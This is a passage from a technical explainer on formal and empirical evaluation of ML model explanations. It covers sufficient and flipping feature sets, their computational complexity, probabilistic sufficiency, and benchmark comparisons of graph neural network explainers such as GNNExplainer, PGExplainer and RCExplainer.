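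Under the "at least $k$ of $n$" rule, each explanation size now has its own probability of preserving the prediction. Suppose $n=5$, $k=3$, and each free feature is on with probability 1/2. If the explanation fixes two features as on, the prediction changes only when all three free features are off, so it is preserved with probability $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. If the explanation fixes only one, at least two of the four free features must be on, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The first row of the table gives the probability for every size, and the other two rows show how it changes when the free features are on less often.

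| How often each free feature is on | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.271 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The curve gives the probability for a fixed size, or the size needed for a fixed $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.85$, two features are enough in the first row, but the other rows require three. The model and the explanation are the same in all three rows, so a probability means little unless the paper also states how the free features were filled in.

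With $n=10$, $k=3$ and coin-toss features, the model predicts the positive class for 94.5% of all inputs, so an empty explanation (size 0) would satisfy $\delta = 0.9$ even though it gives no information about the input.

Flipping sets also have a probabilistic version, in which the features are set at random, but this can make an effective set look weak. With $n=5$ and $k=3$, switching off any three features always flips the prediction. Setting the same three at random flips it only one time in eight, because all three must end up off.

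### Minimal is not the same as smallest

An abductive explanation has no unnecessary features, but another explanation of the same prediction may be smaller. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, illustrate this with the rule $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$. Both {1} and {2,3} are minimal sufficient sets, but {1} is smaller.

The gap becomes much wider if we replace $x_2 \wedge x_3$ with an AND of 99 features. A simple search starts with all 100 features and drops them one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the prediction. If the search tries $x_1$ first, it drops that feature, because the other 99 are enough. It then can't drop anything else, so it returns 99 features even though $x_1$ alone would have been enough.

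Finding the smallest set is much harder for some models than for others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard for models with yes-or-no features:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest flipping set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
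| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check that a given set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, so large cases are usually manageable. For an NP-complete problem, one can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, one can quickly check a counterexample, but proving that there is none can be hard. The hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ are thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard.

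Flipping sets are easier than sufficient sets in two of the three columns because a single changed input proves that a set can flip the prediction. Proving that a set is sufficient requires showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction.

In a decision tree, each leaf with the opposite prediction gives one candidate flipping set, made up of the features that would have to change for the input to reach that leaf. There are no more candidates than leaves, so *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one can list all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction in polynomial time. The same paper notes that one can't list all the sufficient sets in polynomial time.

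For linear models, Barceló and colleagues score each feature by how strongly its current value supports the prediction, then sort them by score. Taking features from the top of the list until they guarantee the prediction gives a smallest sufficient set, and changing features from the top until the prediction flips gives a smallest flipping set. The "at least $k$ of $n$" rule is a linear model in which every feature has the same weight, so any order works.

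Sorting stops working when a linear model can also reject an input. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study models that do this when the score falls between two thresholds. To explain a rejection, the fixed features must keep the score from crossing either threshold, and the best features for one threshold may be poor for the other. Fernandes and Rocha formulated finding the smallest such set as an integer programming problem. The problem is NP-hard, but in tests on ten datasets they solved it faster than an earlier method that didn't guarantee the smallest size. Anchors, a sampling-based explainer, returned even shorter explanations in these tests, but only because its explanations didn't always guarantee the prediction.

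Even finding an explanation close to the smallest size is hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that for neural networks with $n$ features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a probabilistic explanation within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. Returning all the features is always within a factor of $n$ of the smallest non-empty explanation, so guaranteeing a much better result is NP-hard. Decision trees have a similar problem. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that it is hard to tell a tree with a very small and very reliable explanation from one where even moderately reliable explanations need almost every feature.

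These are worst-case results, and the problem can be much easier for particular models. *Explainer* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that for decision trees and some types of logic circuit, a smallest abductive explanation can be computed with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula. Such solvers often handle practical cases well. For large neural networks, however, the worst-case results mean that there is usually no proof that an explainer has found the smallest possible explanation. A benchmark can then show that one explainer finds smaller explanations than another, but not how close either comes to the smallest possible size.

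### Fixing more features can lower the probability

Under the strict definition, a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Probabilistic explanations lack this property, called monotonicity, because a feature's current value can count against the prediction. For example, a majority rule over five features gives a positive prediction for an input with three features on and two off. If no features are fixed and each is set by a fair coin toss, the probability of a positive prediction is 0.5. Fixing one of the "off" features lowers it to 0.3125, because at least three of the other four must now be on.

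Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature example in which removing features one at a time fails. Their decision tree predicts the positive class unless exactly two features are on, and the input is $(1,1,1)$. An empty explanation preserves the prediction with probability 5/8, since five of the eight possible inputs are positive. Fixing one or two features lowers the probability to 1/2. If the required probability $\delta$ is 5/8, a search that starts from all three features can't drop any one of them, so it returns all three, although the empty set meets the requirement. Arenas and colleagues also prove that even a minimal probabilistic explanation for a decision tree can't be found in polynomial time unless P = NP. The one-at-a-time search does work when the explanation must guarantee the prediction.

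Bassan, Huang and Katz found that monotonicity returns if one asks for a global explanation, meaning a single set of features to use for every input, scored by its average probability of preserving the prediction. For the same tree, the scores are:

| Features fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the input (1,1,1) | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average over all eight inputs | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 1 |

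The average can't fall for the following reason. Consider all the inputs that agree on the features fixed so far. Let $p$ be the share of them with the next feature on, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the shares predicted positive with that feature on and off. With two classes, fixing the feature raises the average score within this group by

$$2p(1-p)(g_1-g_0)^2$$

which is never negative. For some inputs the probability falls, as it does for $(1,1,1)$, but the gains for others are at least as large.

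Bassan, Huang and Katz identify two more properties that help a search, and prove that global explanations have them when the features are independent. The score of a sufficient set is supermodular, so a feature adds at least as much when more features are already fixed. In the table, the gains grow from 0.03 to 0.06 and then to 0.375. The score of a flipping set is submodular, so its gains shrink or stay the same as features are added.

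If the input distribution comes from a fixed dataset, monotonicity makes it possible to find a minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. If the features are also independent, a search that always adds the most useful feature comes within a bounded factor of the smallest explanation. Finding a minimal explanation of a single neural network prediction remains NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

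The GNN explainers in these comparisons fall under the hard case because they choose a new set of edges for each input, even though benchmarks average their sufficiency over many inputs. A single set for all inputs would make little sense for molecules, which don't share a common list of bonds.

### One deletion instead of every combination

GNN benchmarks score sufficiency with a weaker test than the strict definition requires. Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three versions of sufficiency by what replaces the features outside the explanation: one fixed baseline value, random values, or every value in an allowed range. GNN benchmarks use a fixed baseline, removing every edge outside the explanation. If an explanation keeps 10 of a molecule's 31 bonds, the other 21 can be present or absent in about 2.1 million combinations. The benchmark tests only the combination in which all 21 are absent.

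One test is enough if every edge can only support the prediction, because removing all the other edges is then the worst case. The "at least $k$ of $n$" rule with every feature on is a model of this kind. When some edges count against the prediction, the test can give misleading results, as it does for the tree that predicts the positive class unless exactly two features are on. Starting from $(1,1,1)$ and switching off everything outside the explanation:

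| Features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction unchanged after one deletion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prediction guaranteed for every combination | No | No | No | Yes |

The benchmark's test gives the empty explanation a perfect score and fails every explanation of size 2. The score is therefore not monotone in explanation size, and measured sufficiency curves for GNN explainers also fall in places as the explanations grow.

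The duality also fails. Changing any one feature flips the prediction, so the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}. Their only hitting set is {1,2,3}, which is also the only abductive explanation. But the smallest set that passes the deletion test is the empty set, which intersects none of the contrastive explanations. The proof of the duality assumed that adding features to a flipping set gives another flipping set, because the added features can keep their values. They can't under the deletion test, where deleting feature 1 flips the prediction but deleting features 1 and 2 together restores it.

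Limiting the combinations does not by itself cause this problem. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the duality still holds if both definitions consider only inputs within a certain distance of the original. In the paper's example, a model with three numerical features has an abductive explanation that includes all three, but a single feature is enough once the inputs have to stay within a distance of 1. A smaller range of allowed changes therefore gives smaller sufficient sets. This range stays the same for every set of features, whereas the deletion test checks a different input for each set.

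Counterfactual explanations are less affected, because one run of the model is enough to confirm that the altered graph gets a different prediction. If edges can only be deleted, the minimal sets whose deletion flips the prediction are exactly the contrastive explanations, since every edge in a minimal set has to change. So the flip rate counts true counterfactuals, but a factual explainer's sufficiency score can count explanations that would fail if some of the missing edges were restored.

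A true counterfactual may stop working if another feature also changes. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use the rule $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ and the input $(1,0,0)$, which is classified as negative. Switching on either feature 2 or feature 3 flips the prediction. Feature 3 keeps it positive whatever the values of the other two, but feature 2 keeps it positive only while feature 1 or feature 3 is on. They propose counterfactuals that also list the features that must keep their values, which guarantees the new prediction whatever values the remaining features take. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these counterfactuals generally needed no more changes than those from popular explainers that lack the guarantee.

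## Comparing factual explainers across explanation sizes

Benchmarks measure each factual explainer's sufficiency at many explanation sizes and plot the results as a curve, because the best explainer may depend on the size. The best explainer for someone who wants five edges may not be the best for someone who can read fifteen.

### Building the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the explainer on each graph to get a score for every edge.
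2. Choose a size $k$ and keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges of each graph.
3. Run the GNN on the kept edges and compute the sufficiency at size $k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of $k$ and plot sufficiency against size.
5. Do the same with the edges in random order, and plot that curve as a baseline.

The explainer scores each graph once, so its five-edge explanation is always part of its ten-edge explanation. But the best five-edge explanation may not be part of the best ten-edge one, so the curve can understate what the explainer could achieve if run separately for each size.

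The random baseline is necessary because a GNN often keeps its prediction on edges that explain nothing. Suppose a model calls a molecule mutagenic only if it finds the three bonds of a nitro group, and calls everything else non-mutagenic. Half of the test molecules have one nitro group each, and every molecule has 31 bonds. Any fragment of a non-mutagenic molecule keeps its prediction, so random edges already score at least 0.5. For a mutagenic molecule, $k$ random bonds include all three nitro bonds with probability

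$$\frac{k(k-1)(k-2)}{31 \cdot 30 \cdot 29}$$

A random selection of bonds contains the whole nitro group with probability 0.027 for ten bonds and 0.25 for twenty, so the random curve is at about 0.51 and 0.63. A perfect explainer reaches 1 with three bonds. An explainer that scores 0.55 with ten bonds has found the nitro group in only about a tenth of the molecules that have one, although the score may look respectable.

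Explainers sometimes do no better than random selection. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) introduces an explainer for graphs whose nodes carry text, and compares it with GNNExplainer and random selection. Random selection reached fidelity comparable to GNNExplainer's. Neighbouring nodes in these graphs often belong to the same category, so almost any large piece of a node's neighbourhood leads to the same prediction. GNNExplainer also often selected nearly the whole neighbourhood.

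Explanation size matters as much as the baseline when comparing fidelity scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports a model on Mutagenicity with a Fidelity− of only 0.37%, which is close to perfect. But the average edge weight in its explanations was about 0.89 out of 1, so they left out very little of the graph.

### GNNExplainer: a mask for each graph

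Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$ that is most informative about the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, it is 1 bit when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when it gives one class 0.99. The trained model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and maximising mutual information means finding the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain.

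Low uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a fragment could make the model certain of a different class. For the question of why a model predicts a certain label, Ying and colleagues use the probability of that label instead. With $A$ for the table of connections, $M$ for the mask and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes each mask value into the range from 0 to 1, the explainer minimises

$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum \sigma(M) + \lambda_2 \sum H\big(\sigma(M)\big)$$

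The first term is small when the masked graph keeps the original prediction $\hat{y}$ probable. The second is the size penalty, and the third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

The formal problem also has a hard size limit, which Ying and colleagues set to 10 for molecules and online discussions. In a curve, $k$ replaces that limit, and the size penalty matters only because it affects the order of the edges.

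The explainer optimises something different from what the benchmark tests. During optimisation, an edge with a mask value of 0.4 still passes on weakened messages, but in the test it is either fully present or absent. A mask can therefore preserve the prediction even when its top ten edges alone do not.

### PGExplainer: one predictor for all graphs

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every graph. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a small neural network to score edges in any graph. Their method, PGExplainer, takes the GNN's final descriptions $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ of the two nodes that an edge joins, and computes a score from them:

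$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([\mathbf{z}_i; \mathbf{z}_j])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network. When the GNN classifies a single node, the input also includes that node's description, because the same edge can matter for one node and not for another.

To train its edge-scoring network, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs in which higher-scoring edges are more likely to appear. It runs the GNN on these subgraphs and adjusts the edge-scoring network to make the GNN's original predictions more probable. The sampling formula gives edges fractional weights so that small changes to the edge-scoring network have a measurable effect. A "temperature" setting controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1.

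Size again enters as a penalty on the scores. Luo and colleagues also describe an optional budget $B$, which penalises only the total edge weight above $B$. With a budget of 5, a total weight of 7 adds a penalty of 2 and a total weight of 4 adds none. Another optional term favours edges that share a node, for explanations that should be connected. They left both options out of their experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair.

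PGExplainer uses one network to score edges in all graphs. If a molecule has two nitro groups in similar surroundings, the GNN gives their atoms similar embeddings, so PGExplainer gives both groups similar scores. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, it highlighted both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and part of one group. A chemist may well prefer to see both groups. But if either group is enough for the prediction, the smallest sufficient explanation contains only one, and PGExplainer will tend to need more edges.

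### SubgraphX, GEM and TAGExplainer

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to prune the graph step by step, mostly exploring the branches that have scored well so far. The search considers only connected subgraphs and limits explanation size instead of penalizing it.

SubgraphX scores each subgraph by its Shapley value, the same average over combinations that Roth used for molecular fragments. Here the combinations are of surrounding nodes. This score can detect a group of bonds that matters only as a whole. Because the number of combinations doubles with every extra node, SubgraphX samples them and ignores nodes too far away to exchange messages with the subgraph.

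GEM and TAGExplainer, like PGExplainer, train a network that can then explain new graphs. GEM constructs target explanations by measuring how much worse the GNN does without a given edge, which is what Granger causality means here. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, to reproduce these explanations. TAGExplainer works in two stages and trains the first without information about the GNN's task. Kosan and colleagues found that adding the second stage did little to improve sufficiency.

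### What each explanation costs

In this literature, transductive methods fit themselves to each input, and inductive methods train once and then explain new inputs. GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and CF² are transductive. PGExplainer, GEM, TAGExplainer and RCExplainer are inductive.

For a graph with $|E|$ edges, a trained PGExplainer takes time proportional to $|E|$, while GNNExplainer takes time proportional to $T|E|$, where $T$ is the number of optimisation steps. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times, excluding the time to train PGExplainer. PGExplainer is therefore faster for explaining thousands of graphs, but may not be for only a few.

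SubgraphX is much slower, taking about 26.5 hours to explain 435 Mutagenicity molecules, or 3.7 minutes each. Explaining all 4,337 molecules in the dataset at that rate would have taken 11 days, so Kosan and colleagues ran SubgraphX only on the test graphs and warn that the smaller sample may have biased its results.

Transductive methods can adjust their scores to the same graph the benchmark tests them on, whereas inductive methods have to rely on patterns from other graphs. Kosan and colleagues consider this an inherent advantage in sufficiency for transductive methods.

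### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark GNNX-BENCH (Kosan et al., 2023) compared seven factual explainers: the five above, CF², and RCExplainer, which looks for edges that support the prediction across a region of similar inputs. CF² and RCExplainer can balance factual against counterfactual goals, so Kosan et al. set both to be purely factual.

The model under explanation was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, with three layers and 20 numbers to describe each node. Kosan and colleagues trained one for each of nine main datasets. The table lists them with the share of an average graph that ten edges make up:

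| Dataset | Graphs | What the GNN predicts | Average edges | Share in ten edges | GNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-SST2 | 70,042 | Sentiment of a film review sentence | 9 | All | 96% |
| AIDS | 2,000 | Activity against HIV | 16 | 62% | 99.9% |
| MUTAG | 188 | Mutagenicity | 20 | 51% | 93% |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | Mutagenicity | 31 | 32% | 87% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | Activity against lung cancer cells | 32 | 31% | 82% |
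| Proteins | 1,113 | Enzyme or not | 73 | 14% | 84% |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | Action or romance, from actors' collaborations | 97 | 10% | 83% |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 | Question-and-answer or discussion thread | 498 | 2% | 90% |
| DD | 1,178 | Enzyme or not | 716 | 1.4% | 74% |

Ten edges are a tiny part of a DD protein but more than the average Graph-SST2 sentence contains. On Graph-SST2, every explainer's curve therefore has to approach 1 by about that size, so only smaller explanations can separate good methods from bad ones. On DD, the same sizes show whether an explainer can preserve a prediction with a tiny fraction of the protein's edges.

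No explainer performed best on every dataset. RCExplainer did exceptionally well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2, and GNNExplainer's ranking also varied between datasets. Some methods have no curve on the larger datasets because they ran out of memory. In an additional test on ogbg-molhiv, a dataset of about 41,000 molecules, the three explainers that Kosan and colleagues ran performed similarly.

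Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer for explaining single inputs and RCExplainer for large numbers of new graphs. In their conference slides, they even state that these two outperform all the others. The curves don't support that as a general rule, since RCExplainer was weak on two of the nine datasets.

GNNExplainer's success has been attributed partly to its objective, which rewards sufficiency directly. PGExplainer has nearly the same objective but did consistently worse than the other inductive methods, so the objective can't fully explain GNNExplainer's success. The more likely cause is that GNNExplainer fits each graph separately.

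The design could have favoured the inductive methods, because they trained on 80% of the graphs and the main curves cover the entire dataset, including those training graphs. Kosan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inductive methods on the test graphs alone and got similar results. However, the benchmark has no random baseline, so its curves can show that one method beats another at a given size, but not how either compares with a random choice of edges.

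PGExplainer's low rank also contrasts with the results in the paper that introduced it. Luo and colleagues reported that it explained whole-graph predictions up to 24.7% better than the best earlier method. They measured whether an explainer scored the edges of a known pattern, such as a nitro group, above all other edges. This differs from sufficiency, so PGExplainer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

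### Why adding edges can lower sufficiency

Every curve must reach 1 once the explanations contain all the edges, but some of the 2023 curves, including PGExplainer's on MUTAG, fell at some point as the explanations grew.

Kosan and colleagues explain this by the way explainers score edges. Each edge gets a single number, but its effect on the prediction depends on which other edges are already there. Take an invented molecule with five bonds, a to e. The model predicts "mutagenic" if a and b are present, unless c is present without d. All five are present, so the prediction is "mutagenic". Here is what happens under two rankings:

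| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction kept with order a, b, c, d, e | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction kept with order a, b, d, c, e | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Swapping c and d removes the dip, so the explainer causes it in this case. The model can also cause a dip, as with the decision tree that gives a positive prediction unless exactly two features are on, where every ranking fails at size 2.

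The curve shows only the net effect over all graphs. Adding a sixth edge can restore the prediction for some graphs and break it for others, so sufficiency can rise or fall. If the edge restores the prediction for 20 graphs in 100 and breaks it for 12, the curve rises by 0.08, and the plot doesn't show that 12 explanations got worse. The same net number of changed predictions moves the curve more on a small dataset. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so a net change of ten predictions shifts its curve by about 0.05.

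A dip means that a larger explanation isn't always the safer choice for a reader who sees only one. Testing the prediction takes only one run of the GNN per size, and one can then return the smallest explanation that preserves the prediction.

### Reading curves that cross

If one explainer's curve is above another's at every size, it dominates, and the choice is easy. Often the curves cross. Here are two invented explainers, A and B, with a random baseline:

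| Edges kept | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Random edges | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A reader with a fixed amount of space can compare the explainers within a column. A is better by 0.10 at four edges, and B is better by 0.12 at eight. The rows show how many edges each explainer needs to reach a given reliability. B needs eight edges to keep at least 90% of predictions, and A can't do it even with ten. The Pareto-optimal points are A at two and four edges and B at six, eight and ten.

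At two edges, B beats the random-selection baseline by only 0.05, so its shortest explanations are almost useless, while A's are already informative.

A and B have identical means, so the means show none of this. They also depend on which sizes are included. Over sizes 2 to 6, A averages 0.73 and B 0.64, but over sizes 6 to 10, A averages 0.82 and B 0.92. An author can therefore make either explainer score higher by choosing the range.

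Kosan and colleagues base their recommendation partly on a chart that averages each explainer's sufficiency over all sizes. This is a reasonable way to summarize nine sets of curves, but a reader who wants explanations of five edges should look at the curves near five. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026), which covers graphs that change over time, condenses its curves into the area under them, which amounts to an average over all sizes, including ones far too large for a person to read. The paper also prints some of the curves and notes that those of its own explainers rise steeply while the explanations are still very small, which is better evidence for most readers than the area.

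### Matched-size comparisons in 2026

The 2023 benchmark left out gradient-based explainers, which measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the model's output. Ying and colleagues had argued that this approach suits graphs badly, because an edge is either present or absent, and a gradient can be very large over a very small interval. Work from 2026 evaluates these explainers more favorably.

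Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, build on Integrated Gradients. That method starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. For a model output $f$, input $X$ and blank input $X'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \tau(X - X')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau$$

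The scores of all features add up exactly to $f(X) - f(X')$. In practice, software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, so the total differs slightly from this value.

Feng and colleagues' framework, APEX, removes this error by changing the GNN. Each block of the new GNN uses only linear operations and squares, so the output is a polynomial in the input features. A block can at most double the polynomial's degree, so after $L$ blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical integration rule, integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points. With four blocks, the gradient has degree at most 15, so eight points are enough, whereas Feng and colleagues used 50 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

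Experiments on five datasets, including Mutagenicity and Graph-SST2, compared APEX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. All methods had to keep the same share of each graph. APEX had the lowest Fidelity−, meaning that keeping only its selections best preserved the prediction, and the highest Fidelity+, meaning that removing them lowered the prediction's probability the most. The altered GNN was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, at 81.0% against 81.8% on Mutagenicity.

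Most of APEX's success comes from Integrated Gradients. When Feng and colleagues ran every explainer on the same polynomial GNN, ordinary Integrated Gradients did almost exactly as well as APEX, and the other methods still did worse. APEX therefore needs fewer evaluations to give the same kind of explanation, but it doesn't rank nodes better. It also can't explain an existing GNN exactly unless that GNN is a polynomial.

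The comparison with edge-based methods is indirect. APEX scores nodes, so Feng and colleagues had to convert the explanations of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer from edges to the nodes they connect. They also kept all edges and shuffled the features of nodes outside the explanation, whereas GNNX-BENCH deletes edges.

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that edges can affect a model's output jointly. Its explainer, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters around the best-connected nodes and splits a cluster further if the resulting parts are denser. It then measures how far the model's output falls when it removes each cluster or each edge between clusters. The explanation consists of all the clusters and between-cluster edges whose removal lowers the output more than removing an average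 single edge does.

Chen and colleagues score explainers by Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, averaged over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. The output on the whole graph cancels out in this subtraction, leaving the output on the explanation minus the output on the rest of the graph. These are the results, in percent, for a GCN on five of the datasets from the 2023 benchmark:

| Explainer | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | Proteins | IMDB-B | DD |
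|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 1.3 | 4.0 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 12.7 | 3.6 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 20.1 |
| GradCAM (gradient-based) | 18.7 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 66.9 |
| Eig-Search | 57.7 | 57.6 | 28.5 | 24.1 | 88.5 |
| SeeExplainer | 87.7 | 82.5 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 96.1 |

SeeExplainer had the best score on all ten datasets, with both types of GNN that Chen and colleagues tested, but its explanations were probably not the same size as those of the other methods. Chen and colleagues explain that it has no setting for size, and its score varied by less than one ten-millionth between sparsity levels, so it must have returned the same explanation whether the other methods kept half of the edges or a tenth. They don't report how large its explanations were. Size strongly affects this score, because a larger explanation brings the kept part closer to the whole graph and leaves less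 in the remainder.

The result for Eig-Search, which selects a fixed number of important edges, is easier to trust. Eig-Search beat GNNExplainer in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and GNN, and beat PGExplainer in 17.

A broader comparison also puts gradient methods ahead, although it measures deletion instead of sufficiency. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) deletes edges in order of score, highest first, and records how often this lowers the model's output faster than deleting them in random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5. In node classification, Integrated Gradients scored 0.87 and the simpler Input×Gradient 0.86, while GNNExplainer scored 0.54. GNNExplainer also took 0.87 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.01 for Input×Gradient.

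GNNExplainer's score may be slightly too low, because Nerini and colleagues count ties as failures. GNNExplainer also optimises for keeping the prediction, whereas deletion is closer to a test of necessity. It did much better at ranking node features, scoring 0.90, against 0.94 for the best methods.

Together these studies weaken the 2023 recommendation of GNNExplainer for single inputs. On graph classification, Integrated Gradients and Eig-Search both outperformed it at matched sizes, and Integrated Gradients needs no mask optimisation. GNNExplainer has mostly kept its lead over PGExplainer, scoring higher in 14 of the 20 combinations in Chen and colleagues' results, though often only slightly. None of the three 2026 comparisons included RCExplainer, so the recommendation of that method remains untested against the newer ones.

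## Comparing counterfactual explainers by flips and edits

A counterfactual explainer usually returns a finished set of edits for each input, so its results on a dataset give a single point instead of a curve. The point's coordinates are the share of predictions flipped and the average number of edits per flip. Its position depends mostly on how the explainer searches, especially on which edits it can make and what limits their number.

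### Learned deletions, shared boundaries and rebuilt graphs

CF-GNNExplainer learns an edge mask for one input, as GNNExplainer does, but it looks for deletions that change the prediction. Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*, set out its loss function before adapting it to a more general kind of graph. If $A$ is the table of connections, $P$ the mask and $\hat{y}$ the original prediction, the explainer minimises

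$$\mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(A \odot P) = \hat{y}\big)\,\log p(\hat{y} \mid A \odot P) + \beta\, d(P)$$

The first term falls as the model becomes less confident in the original class, and the indicator sets it to zero once the prediction flips. The second term, $d(P)$, measures how far the mask has moved from the original edges, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The search weakens the edges that support the prediction until the prediction flips. After the flip, only the distance penalty remains, and it restores the weakened edges. The search therefore stays close to the point where the prediction changes, which keeps the explanations small. It also means that some flips achieved with the fractional mask can disappear when a threshold turns the mask into definite deletions. The search can also fail on very confident predictions, because the loss hardly responds to changes in the mask and the search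 can run out of steps before the prediction flips.

Veglianti and colleagues tested their own version of the method with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and at 0.5. On PubMed, a set of research papers, the higher value cut the average explanation from 5.6 removals to 3.7 but lowered the flip rate from 92% to 79%. When they instead searched for the largest workable $\beta$ for each paper, the method flipped 98% with 7.4 removals and took almost nine times as long as with 0.5. The same explainer can have several combinations of flip rate and explanation size, and a benchmark usually shows only one of them.

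RCExplainer trains a single network to explain all graphs. It first finds boundaries inside the GNN that separate many graphs of one class from the rest, then trains the network to pick edges whose removal moves a graph across those boundaries. A boundary shared by many graphs is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one graph, so the chosen edges should be less sensitive to small changes in the input.

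CLEAR uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses the graph, adds some random variation, and rebuilds it, rather than selecting edits one by one. A penalty pushes the new graph towards the original. But every bond that the network fails to reproduce counts as an edit, even if it doesn't affect the prediction. This probably explains CLEAR's very high edit counts.

### The 2023 results

Kosan and colleagues compared these two methods with CF², set to be purely counterfactual, on six graph-classification datasets. Each cell gives the sufficiency and then the average number of edits, and lower is better for both.

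| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.40, 1.10 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.55, 17.15 | RCExplainer, CF² |
| Mutagenicity | 0.40, 1.01 | 0.50, 2.78 | Out of memory | RCExplainer |
| AIDS | 0.91, 1.00 | 0.98, 5.25 | 0.84, 164.9 | RCExplainer, CLEAR |
| Proteins | 0.96, 1.00 | 1.00, no flips | Out of memory | RCExplainer |
| IMDB-B | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.81, 8.57 | 0.96, 218.6 | RCExplainer |
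| ogbg-molhiv | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.96, 10.45 | Out of memory | RCExplainer |

On AIDS, RCExplainer dominates CF² because it flips more predictions with fewer edits. CLEAR flips the most predictions but makes by far the most edits, so neither CLEAR nor RCExplainer dominates the other. On MUTAG, RCExplainer dominates CLEAR. It fails to dominate CF² only because CF² makes 0.1 fewer edits on average.

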